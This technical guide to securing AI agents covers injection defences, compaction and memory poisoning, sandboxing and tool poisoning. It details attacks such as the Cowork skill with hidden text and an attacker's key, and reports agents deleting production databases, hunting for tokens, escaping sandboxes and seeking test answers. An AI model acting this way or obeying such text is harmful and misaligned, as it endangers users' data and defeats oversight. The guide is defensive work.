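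Each test pairs a user task with an attack. The table gives the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal was carried out, except in the last row, which gives the share of user tasks completed under attack.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking attacks | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack attacks | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
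| Average of the three | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but the test is weak evidence of how it would perform against a capable attacker. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies, and covered only eight user tasks from each area. The three repeat runs show that the result is stable but don't show that it generalises. The only adaptive template did worse on average than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and LaunchSafe is building its own product on the same approach.

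The defence also reduced task completion by two-fifths, with the entire drop in Slack and office work. The defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. A better model might write less restrictive policies.

A later experiment found the weakness that the adaptive template targeted. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave a Progent-protected agent a notice that stated the attacker's bank account as plain data, with no instruction. In 8 of 80 sessions, Progent updated its policy during the task to allow a payment to that account. Untrusted content can therefore authorise actions if a model can widen the policy after reading it. Progent can be set to allow only updates that narrow the policy, and designers who don't need updates that widen it should use that setting.

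### Memory, summaries and sub-agents

A label attached when an agent first reads a text is of little use if the system drops it when the text moves. Agents commonly move text through memory that lasts between sessions, summaries the harness makes when a long conversation fills the context, and reports from sub-agents.

The best evidence that retrieved content can gain the user's authority comes from summaries. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the harness has a model condense the earlier turns, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in all of them the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Progent and similar systems derive their policies from the latest user message, so after compaction they treat the summary, including anything kept from hostile documents, as if the user had written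 it.

In the main experiment, the user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as ordinary information. The session is then compacted into a summary, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it. When an agent acted on the summary's policy, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

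Better summaries won't solve this. The strongest summarising models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they mostly left plain data unflagged. Fei and colleagues prove that no system working from text alone can do much better when the forgery is good. Let *p*(real) be the chance that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

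*p*(real) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well any test could tell genuine records from forged ones. If the attacker copies the style of a landlord's notice perfectly, TV is zero, and the system accepts the forgery exactly as often as the real thing.

The remedy is to give the summary to the agent but not to the policy writer, which receives only the user's messages. The harness tags these messages cryptographically on arrival and keeps them unchanged. If one is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked episodes, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary, and the check took under half a millisecond per request. Freezing the policy at the first request would also keep summaries out of it, but agents could then do less of the user's later work. In sessions without attacks, they completed the user's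 second task in only 7 of 60 cases with a frozen policy, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy was renewed. OpenAI made a related change to Guardian, the Codex component that reviews actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words rather than the user's.

CaMeL bases authorisation on tagged values instead of the latest message. It did much better after compaction, but the attacker's action still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking episodes.

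Memory creates the same problem over a longer period. In memory poisoning, hostile content gets the agent to store something that will mislead it later. Some harnesses load a project instruction file as a user message at the start of each session. If the agent can edit that file, an injection in one session can become a standing user instruction in later sessions. Stored records can also expose private data to the wrong person. Qu and colleagues give the example of one user's budget appearing in another user's session. Memory also undermines the fence, because a new session is isolated only if nothing carries over from the old one.

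Text can lose its label on the way to a sub-agent and on the way back. Fei and colleagues report that a Claude Code sub-agent receives the parent agent's prompt as its user message. If the parent has just read a hostile page, part of that page may arrive as the user's request. The sub-agent's report may then enter the parent's context as ordinary text, even though the sub-agent has been reading the open web. Fei and colleagues measured neither route in detail, so nobody knows how often attacks succeed this way.

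A memory entry, summary or report takes the least trusted label and the narrowest list of readers found among its sources, and the harness stores those labels where the agent can't edit them. An untrusted memory can still inform the agent's answers, but it can't authorise an action. Because labels only get stricter, nearly everything in memory will be untrusted after a few weeks. Storing the user's own instructions separately, word for word, keeps at least those usable.

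### Choosing a design

Plan-then-execute is the natural choice for fixed tasks, such as processing invoices or sending appointment reminders. A developer can often write the plan as ordinary code and use a model only to extract or summarise text. Recipients, account numbers and amounts should come from the user or from company records. If they must come from a document, the harness should check their labels. Adding a fence has almost no downside if the agent only reports to its user after reading. An agent that has to send a message or make a payment after reading needs labels or approval of the exact call.

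In open-ended research, each page determines what the agent reads next, so no plan can be fixed in advance, and a fence that revoked web access at the first page would end the work. It is better to let the agent browse freely but give it no private data and no tools that change anything, and to keep its report labelled untrusted. If the work also needs private documents, the agent can finish the web research and lose its web access before opening them. That order corresponds to the middle position in Dongol's comparison. It protects the documents but not anything already in the agent's memory, so the agent should start with an empty memory. The final report may still be wrong or slanted.

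Coding is the hardest of the three to fit into these designs. A coding agent reads issues, other people's packages and error messages, and chooses each command in response to the last result. Under FIDES, its context would become untrusted within a few steps, and every consequential command would then need approval. Designers can more realistically assume that hostile text could make the agent run any command, and run the agent where no single command can do much harm. The agent then only proposes a change to the code. A separate process, whose permissions the agent can't alter, merges, publishes and deploys the change only if a reviewer has approved the change itself, not the agent's description of it.

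## Limiting the damage from the model's own mistakes

An agent can delete the wrong database even if it has read no hostile content. Fixed plans and trust labels are little help when the model makes a mistake while following the user's instruction. The useful safeguards either show an action's effect before it runs or make that effect reversible.

### How agents go wrong without an attacker

Sometimes the agent has a fact wrong. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code in February 2026 with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure based on a "state file" listing what it manages. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of existing infrastructure. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and copied the old file across for comparison. The agent loaded that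 file, which listed a live course platform, and ran `terraform destroy`. Grigorev let the command run because it looked logical. It deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and every snapshot he could see.

Sometimes the agent misunderstands the instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

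*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways from exact to vague. Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Naming the target mattered most. When the instruction identified it exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when the wording placed the task on a shared or production system (64.0%) as when it placed the task on a contained one (65.5%). The models were small and are now dated, and much of the wording was deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict everyday performance. But they suggest designers shouldn't count on a model being more careful when the stakes are higher.

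An agent can also understand the request and then go beyond it, as in OpenAI's example of the unrequested subscription renewal. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that Claude Code never overreached when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. Stating the scope is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort, but it protects only users who remember to do it. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the same study found much less overreach in a framework that asks before continuing.

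### Why better models don't remove the problem

When a login fails, a weak agent stops, but a more capable one may look for another way in. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic says its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

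These are one company's anecdotes, not a measured trend. People also give better models more access, so the worst possible mistake can become more damaging even as mistakes become rarer. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it says it would have rejected a year earlier.

### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a testing environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume without being asked.

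The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes at Railway, the company's hosting provider. One request deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that deletions made through Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, while those made through its API took effect immediately. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token.

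The volume's backups were lost with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his account before the recovery. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the company recovered all the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Crane as saying the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive found out. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the deletion of backups.

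Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what caused its action. If this one is right, the agent had a false belief and also acted outside its task.

### Choosing safeguards

The table applies five safeguards to the two deletions.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Grigorev | Main cost |
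|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Would help only if it showed the effect at Railway | A Terraform preview would have listed the live database | Time, and a competent reviewer |
| Separate permission to apply changes | Would have blocked the deletion if the stored token lacked that permission | Would have required Grigorev to run the command himself | Work waits for approval |
| Cap on the number of requests | No help, because one request was enough | Might have stopped the deletion partway | Large legitimate jobs need exceptions |
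| Delayed deletion | Would have allowed an undo | Would have allowed an undo | Storage, and unwanted data stays longer |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Restored the data | Restored the data after 24 hours | Storage and regular restore tests |

A preview has to show a command's effects because the command's text may not reveal them, as with the hidden Git script described earlier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs each command there with the network off. A separate model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

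In one test, a database update also dropped three tables. Caper blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Across 102 tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks, while the same reviewer without the report blocked 61.8%. But Caper can't preview what happens on someone else's servers. In the PocketOS case, it could have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not the loss of the volume.

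Separating permission to propose changes from permission to apply them also works for outside services. Grigorev's agents now write Terraform plans, and he reviews them and runs the commands himself. This separation is enforced only if the agent cannot access the credentials needed to apply changes.

Limits should measure the effect of an agent's actions, not the number of requests. A cap of ten deletion requests an hour would have allowed the single request that emptied PocketOS's volume. A cap on records deleted or money spent is more useful, and setting it per hour also gives someone time to notice a run of errors.

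An agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it, which delayed deletion doesn't cover. Versioned storage protects against this by keeping the earlier contents, so it makes sense to use it with Cowork's option of letting an agent write to a folder but not delete from it.

Backups need separate credentials and testing. Grigorev had assumed his automatic snapshots would still exist if the database was deleted. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control, and each night a program restores one and runs a simple query on it. He also turned on deletion protection, but notes that anyone with the right access can switch it off with a command. Deletion protection is therefore an independent boundary only if the agent lacks that access.

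### Effects that nobody can reverse

None of these safeguards can retrieve a disclosed secret. Cancelling a leaked password stops further use but doesn't erase anything a thief has already copied. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent its changes after each command so that the agent can undo them. On a benchmark that included leaks, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval. They point out that an agent can't recall a credential it has sent.

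Emails, public posts and some payments have the same problem. Even a full restoration doesn't undo some losses, such as the disrupted Saturday at the rental counters. The control has to act before these effects occur.

### What automatic review catches

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model that reviews proposed actions. Anthropic says this model catches about 83% of overeager behaviours before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check re-examines whatever was flagged. File edits inside the project skip both checks.

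The 83% catch rate is based on only 52 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic reports that the reviewer missed 17% of the 52, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

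In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly authorised overwriting the project's shared history.

The practical effect of a 17% miss rate depends on how often the agent oversteps. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, 10,000 calls would include ten overeager ones. The reviewer would stop about eight and miss about two, while blocking about 40 harmless calls. After a block, the agent looks for another route, and the reviewer may miss the new attempt. Auto mode limits these retries by falling back to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

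Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving prompts inattentively. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to judge than actions whose safety depends on what the user meant, and the testers weren't protecting their own work.

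Outside tests have been less favourable. Under auto mode, 62.7% of Wu and colleagues' tasks with hidden harm ended in harm, though the reviewer was another company's model. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of 128 ambiguous operations scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them made through file edits that it doesn't review. These results don't give a miss rate for everyday work, but they show that the 83% doesn't carry over to harm hidden in a script or to deliberately vague requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

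### Two mistakes a month

Suppose an agent carries out 200 destructive operations a month, such as deletions and overwrites, and gets 1% of them wrong. The expected number of mistakes is

200 × 0.01 = 2 a month.

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An automatic reviewer that caught 83% of the errors would still miss an average of 0.34 a month, or about four a year. The company should therefore plan to restore data regularly, even with a good reviewer.

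Hourly snapshots limit how much data is lost to each mistake. If the agent wipes a set of records at 2:50 and the last snapshot was at 2:00, the company loses 50 minutes of changes to those records. The loss is at most about an hour of changes and averages half that, so with two mistakes a month the company would lose about an hour of changes in total.

This holds only if someone notices the error while a clean snapshot still exists. If the company keeps snapshots for 48 hours and finds the error on the third day, every remaining snapshot contains the damage. Even with a clean snapshot, rolling back the whole database after ten hours also discards ten hours of good work, so the company should restore only the damaged records where it can.

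### Why an attacker can defeat limits sized for accidents

The calculation assumes that mistakes are roughly random. An attacker who controls the agent would choose the most harmful actions that the limits allow. Under a cap of 20 deleted records a day, an accident might remove 20 old newsletters, while an attacker could pick the 20 largest unpaid invoices. An attacker could also alter a few records at a time until the last clean snapshot expires, or request a deletion on Friday evening so that a 48-hour delay ends before anyone returns on Monday.

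Some permitted actions are harmful only when an attacker directs them. Anthropic describes a case in which Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. An agent is unlikely to do that by accident, because it would need someone else's key. Previews can also fail against attackers. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt, and they warn that hostile code could detect the preview and do nothing harmful until it ends.

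To set limits that also hold against attackers, the designer has to work out the most harmful sequence of actions the limits allow. As with the refund agent described earlier, the loss depends on how often someone checks. An agent that can delete 20 records a day can delete 140 between weekly readings of the deletion log. The deletion delay should be longer than the longest gap between checks, and the agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten that delay.

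## Isolating the agent's files, processes and network

If hostile text can make a coding agent run any command, something outside the agent has to limit what a command can do. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach. It works equally well whether the agent has been hijacked or has made a mistake, because it doesn't depend on why a command ran. But a sandbox can't distinguish a good use of a permitted file or website from a bad one. For example, the Claude Cowork upload mentioned earlier broke none of the sandbox's rules.

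### Three kinds of boundary

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A hostile program can use these calls to read files it shouldn't, or to exploit a kernel bug and take over the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in which component handles the calls.

In an operating-system sandbox, the machine's own kernel handles a program's system calls but applies extra restrictions to that program and everything it starts. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands start with little delay, but they still reach the real kernel, so a kernel bug could let a command escape the sandbox. Ordinary containers have the same weakness. Each has its own view of the files, processes and network, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that they all share the host's kernel and therefore its bugs.

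gVisor puts its own program, the Sentry, between a container and the kernel. The Sentry answers system calls itself and can make only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would first have to break the Sentry, then find a kernel bug that those few calls can reach.

How much isolation slows an agent depends on the workload. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of an intercepted system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for an ordinary one. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new connection and 20% to 40% more overhead on sequential file reads. Neither matters much when the model takes half a second to three seconds to respond. Compatibility may be a bigger problem, since *Sandlock* (2026) warns that some build tools depend on fine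 details of system calls.

A virtual machine (VM) gives the agent its own kernel. The hypervisor, which shares the physical hardware among VMs, enforces the boundary, so an attacker who takes over the VM's kernel doesn't directly gain control of the host. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, Firecracker, a stripped-down VM system, can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. A 125-millisecond start is negligible for an hour's work, but it would more than triple the time for a 50-millisecond command if each command ran in its own new VM.

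VMs aren't necessarily the strongest of the three, though people usually rank them first. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that the code a VM uses to imitate hardware can be more complex than a system call, and its bugs just as dangerous. gVisor's developers have an interest in making that argument, but Anthropic's guide also says VMs aren't automatically more secure than gVisor.

### Anthropic's three products

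Anthropic uses a different isolation boundary for each of its main agent products. It bases the choice partly on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| Product | Boundary | What enforces it | What the agent's code can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The Sentry | Temporary files for that session | No access to the user's own files and no lasting workspace |
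| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | The user's own kernel | Writes to the project folder, reads from most of the disk, approved websites | Some tools fail, and the user has to judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | VM on the user's machine | The hypervisor | Folders the user has chosen, approved websites | Starting a full VM, which can fail |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. Sandboxed commands can read most of the disk, including credential files, unless the user blocks access to them. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and Claude may ask to retry a blocked command outside it. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says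 the shell sandbox isn't enough by itself and recommends isolating the whole Claude Code process.

Cowork originally ran its whole harness inside the VM, so Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness to the host and kept only code execution in the VM. It says this had minimal effect on security because the VM still limits what the code can reach. But the harness and local MCP servers, which also moved to the host, are now part of the trusted computing base for the user's machine. The VM also hides the agent's activity from a company's security monitoring.

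Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, while 35 never had. The respondents came from the author's professional network, a startup community and a university course, so the figures are only a rough guide. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, the most common complaints were getting the network to work and having to set everything up again, with eight mentions each. But most of the non-users said they had never considered a sandbox, so making sandboxes easier to use may matter less than turning them on by default.

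### What the 84% measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the 84% fall in Claude Code's permission prompts mentioned earlier. The figure is for the company's internal use, where users now see about 16 prompts for every 100 they saw before.

The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people judge the remaining prompts better. In Yan's study, described earlier, people who saw fewer prompts were no more careful. The figure may not apply to companies that need many outside services, since each new website can trigger a prompt.

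Commands that used to need approval now run unreviewed because they stay inside the sandbox, but one of them could still delete the user's work in the project folder. The 84% figure is therefore not the share of actions that were harmless. Replacing approval with a sandbox makes most sense when the user can restore or do without everything the agent can change.

### Choosing which files to expose

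An agent that summarises contracts needs read-only access to the contracts and an empty folder for its summaries. It doesn't need the user's other documents. Prasakis's sandbox, SideKernel, instead mounts (makes available inside the sandbox) whatever folder the user starts it from, with permission to read and change everything in it. This is convenient, but a user who starts it in their home folder exposes far more than most tasks require.

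Cowork lets the user mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Another option is an overlay, which saves the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the original files untouched. The user can then inspect the changes and apply or discard them.

Read-only access keeps an agent from damaging files but not from disclosing their contents. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that code folders often contain credentials and suggests copying only the necessary source files into the sandbox. With write access, an agent that can edit its own settings may be able to give itself more access next time. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from changing its settings and certain files that run code at startup, even in folders where the commands can otherwise write.

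A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can defeat an access check that looks only at the text of a path. Suppose an agent may read anything under `/work/contracts`, and that folder contains a link named `archive` that points to the user's private keys. The path `/work/contracts/archive` starts with the permitted folder, so the check passes and the program opens the keys. The program should instead follow the link and check where it leads. It also has to open the same file it checked, because an agent with write access might change the link between the check and the opening.

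File limits and network limits depend on each other. *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Denying network access by default

Egress control restricts which data or requests may leave an environment. The safest starting point is to deny everything and then allow what the task requires. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. Most database clients and some other tools don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed address.

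Some agents can run their code without network access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on company servers, typically gives code sandboxes no outside access. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve the exception, and the traffic passes through a proxy that inspects it.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), an allowlist of four domains blocked every attempted leak, while defences that relied on the model stopped fewer than half of the attacks. But the attacker's domain was clearly outside the allowlist, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker can use a permitted domain.

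### The Claude Cowork upload

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated file exfiltration from Cowork within days of its release. Willison (2026) publicised the demonstration on 14 January. Cowork's VM blocked most outside addresses but had to allow `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's own service.

In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. The user also uploads a Word document found online that is disguised as a skill, a package of instructions for a kind of task. The document contains the attacker's instructions, hidden in tiny white text. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the files with this skill, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file to Anthropic's file service.

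The hidden text also contained an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The service stores an uploaded file in the account whose key was used for the upload, so the loan file went to the attacker, who could then ask Claude questions about it. The file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

The proxy allowed the upload because the destination, `api.anthropic.com`, was on its list. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the VM, but this didn't stop the upload because the attacker supplied a key.

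The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a separate test Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records after reading a malicious guide. PromptArmor says researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy, inside the VM, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects uploads made with any other key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because its servers can't tell Cowork requests apart from other customers' requests.

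Because the proxy runs inside the VM, code that took full control of the VM might be able to tamper with it. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel and would still work after such a takeover. The fix stops the attack PromptArmor demonstrated, but it is probably easier to defeat than a check outside the VM.

### Allowing operations instead of domains

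Anthropic now suggests treating each allowed domain as permission to use every function available there, whereas it had thought of its list as a set of safe destinations. An agent that can contact a code-hosting site to download a library may also be able to upload private files to a stranger's repository. A narrower rule specifies the operation and, where it matters, the account that receives the data.

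| What the agent needs | What an allowed domain may also permit | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model service | Uploads to any Anthropic account | Accept only this VM's session token |
| Saving code to GitHub | Uploads to an attacker's repository | Allow changes only to the branch chosen for the task |
| A package from a public registry | Publishing a package that contains private data | Allow only downloads of the required packages |

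The first rule is the fix Anthropic made. Anthropic also applies the second rule to Claude Code on the web, where a proxy checks the branch before adding the user's real GitHub credential to the request. For the third, *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy with rules for the host, path and type of request. The paper also reports that a registry could undermine a coding exercise by supplying the fix the agent was supposed to write. The right rule therefore depends on the task as well as the website.

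To enforce such rules, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic and read it. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't do this by default. It relies on the hostname the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could reach addresses outside the allowlist. A proxy that decrypts traffic gives more control, but it can read everything the agent sends, and the sandbox has to trust its certificates. Even if a rule permits only downloads, a little private data can leak in the addresses the agent requests.

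### What a locked-down environment costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how such restrictions affected twelve coding agents. The strictest setting limited the network to a fixed list of domains, made most system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Across 89 tasks, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent. The average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

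Some of that loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the rules prohibited. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, and the remaining restrictions lowered it by less than two more points. That is encouraging for file and network limits, but the researchers didn't test them separately or with administrator rights intact.

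The agents rarely gave up. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the added cost came almost entirely from agents building workarounds, such as compiling tools they couldn't download. When the standard solution still worked under the restrictions, the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. When only a modified solution worked, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company can estimate the effect in advance by running a known solution under the planned restrictions. The study didn't measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

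### Checking that the boundary exists

In 2026, agents reached external systems from test and training environments that were supposed to contain them. Prasakis cites OpenAI agents that escaped a sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't intended the attack. Until someone tests an environment, its isolation is only an assumption, even if a diagram or settings file describes it as isolated.

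Davidovich and colleagues tested their sandbox before every run. Automated probes inside it attempted each prohibited action and tested for ways around the restrictions. Other probes confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required probe failed, the system discarded the sandbox and started again instead of running the agent without protection.

A sandbox test can easily check the wrong environment. Commands that a user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test Claude's restrictions. Anthropic's separate sandbox program can start normally even if its default settings file is missing. It then blocks the network, but the user may think their own rules are in force.

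Changes to an agent's access during a run also need checking. *Avalon-M1* describes environments that have wider network access during setup than when the agent is working. The proxy closes every connection opened under the old rules before reporting that the new rules are active. Otherwise, the agent might be able to use a connection left over from setup.

Probes can only test routes that somebody has thought of, so a second boundary is useful, provided it doesn't depend on the first. For example, a company can put the sandbox behind a firewall that the agent can't reconfigure and that allows traffic only to the proxy, then check the firewall's logs to confirm that nothing else gets out. Designers should also do their most thorough testing on the components they wrote themselves. Anthropic found that the established hypervisors and gVisor had held up, while its custom proxy had let the Cowork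 upload through.

### What isolation can't prevent

An agent can still misuse whatever the designer has put inside the boundary. If Cowork has permission to change a folder, a hostile document could make it corrupt every file there without escaping the VM. A coding agent could add a hidden flaw to a program that the company later runs outside the sandbox. gVisor makes a similar point about databases, which a sandbox may do little to protect because an attacker who gets in already has the data.

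Isolation also doesn't keep data from the model provider, which still receives every file Claude reads.

Services the agent needs for its work are open to the same misuse. The hypothetical invoice agent could run in the strongest VM, with network access only to its mail, its documents and the payment service. A hostile email could still make it pay the full $500,000, because making payments is part of its job. The company would still need the limit at the payment service described earlier.

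## Using packages, tools and skills that may be compromised

The hypothetical invoice agent relies on another firm's program to turn PDF invoices into text. If that program is compromised, it can run hostile code with whatever access the agent's environment allows, and it can put hostile instructions into the agent's context. A company can greatly reduce the risk from hostile code by pinning exact versions and waiting a few days before installing new ones. Those measures are less effective against hostile instructions, and a company can't apply them to a tool that runs on someone else's server.

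### What a code audit misses

Anthropic points out that the traditional checks on a dependency (reading its source, pinning its version, verifying its signature) address hostile code but miss prompt injection. An auditor looking for code that does something wrong can overlook an injected instruction because it is written in ordinary language.

For example, an MCP server gives the harness a name, a description and a list of arguments for each of its tools. The harness puts these in the context so that the model knows how to call the tools. Suppose the PDF converter's description ends with an instruction to read the agent's settings file first and copy its contents into a "notes" argument. The converter's code might only convert files and log its inputs, which would look ordinary to an auditor. But a model that followed the description would pass the API key to the converter, which would write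 it to the log.

This is tool poisoning. The description stays in the context even when the agent doesn't use the converter, so it can also affect how the agent uses its other tools. Reading the descriptions as carefully as the code helps, but it doesn't protect against malicious data passed on by an uncompromised tool. The trust labels described earlier address that risk.

### Who can change each dependency

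| Dependency | Who can change it | When it runs or enters the context | What authority it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Its maintainers, and anyone who takes over their accounts or build system | At installation, on import, or whenever the language starts | Everything the account running it can do |
| Local MCP server | The same people, plus anyone who can edit the agent's tool settings | Code when the agent starts; descriptions in each session | The user's account, unless a sandbox limits it, and any keys in its settings |
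| Remote MCP server | Its operator, at any time | Code at each call, on the operator's machine; descriptions in each session | The data and tokens the agent sends it, and influence over the agent's other tools |
| Skill | Its publisher, and whoever controls any page it links to | Instructions when the agent loads it; scripts when the agent runs them | Usually the user's full privileges |
| Project configuration | Anyone who can write to the project, including packages and the agent | When the agent opens the folder | The user's account, and sometimes the standing of a user instruction |

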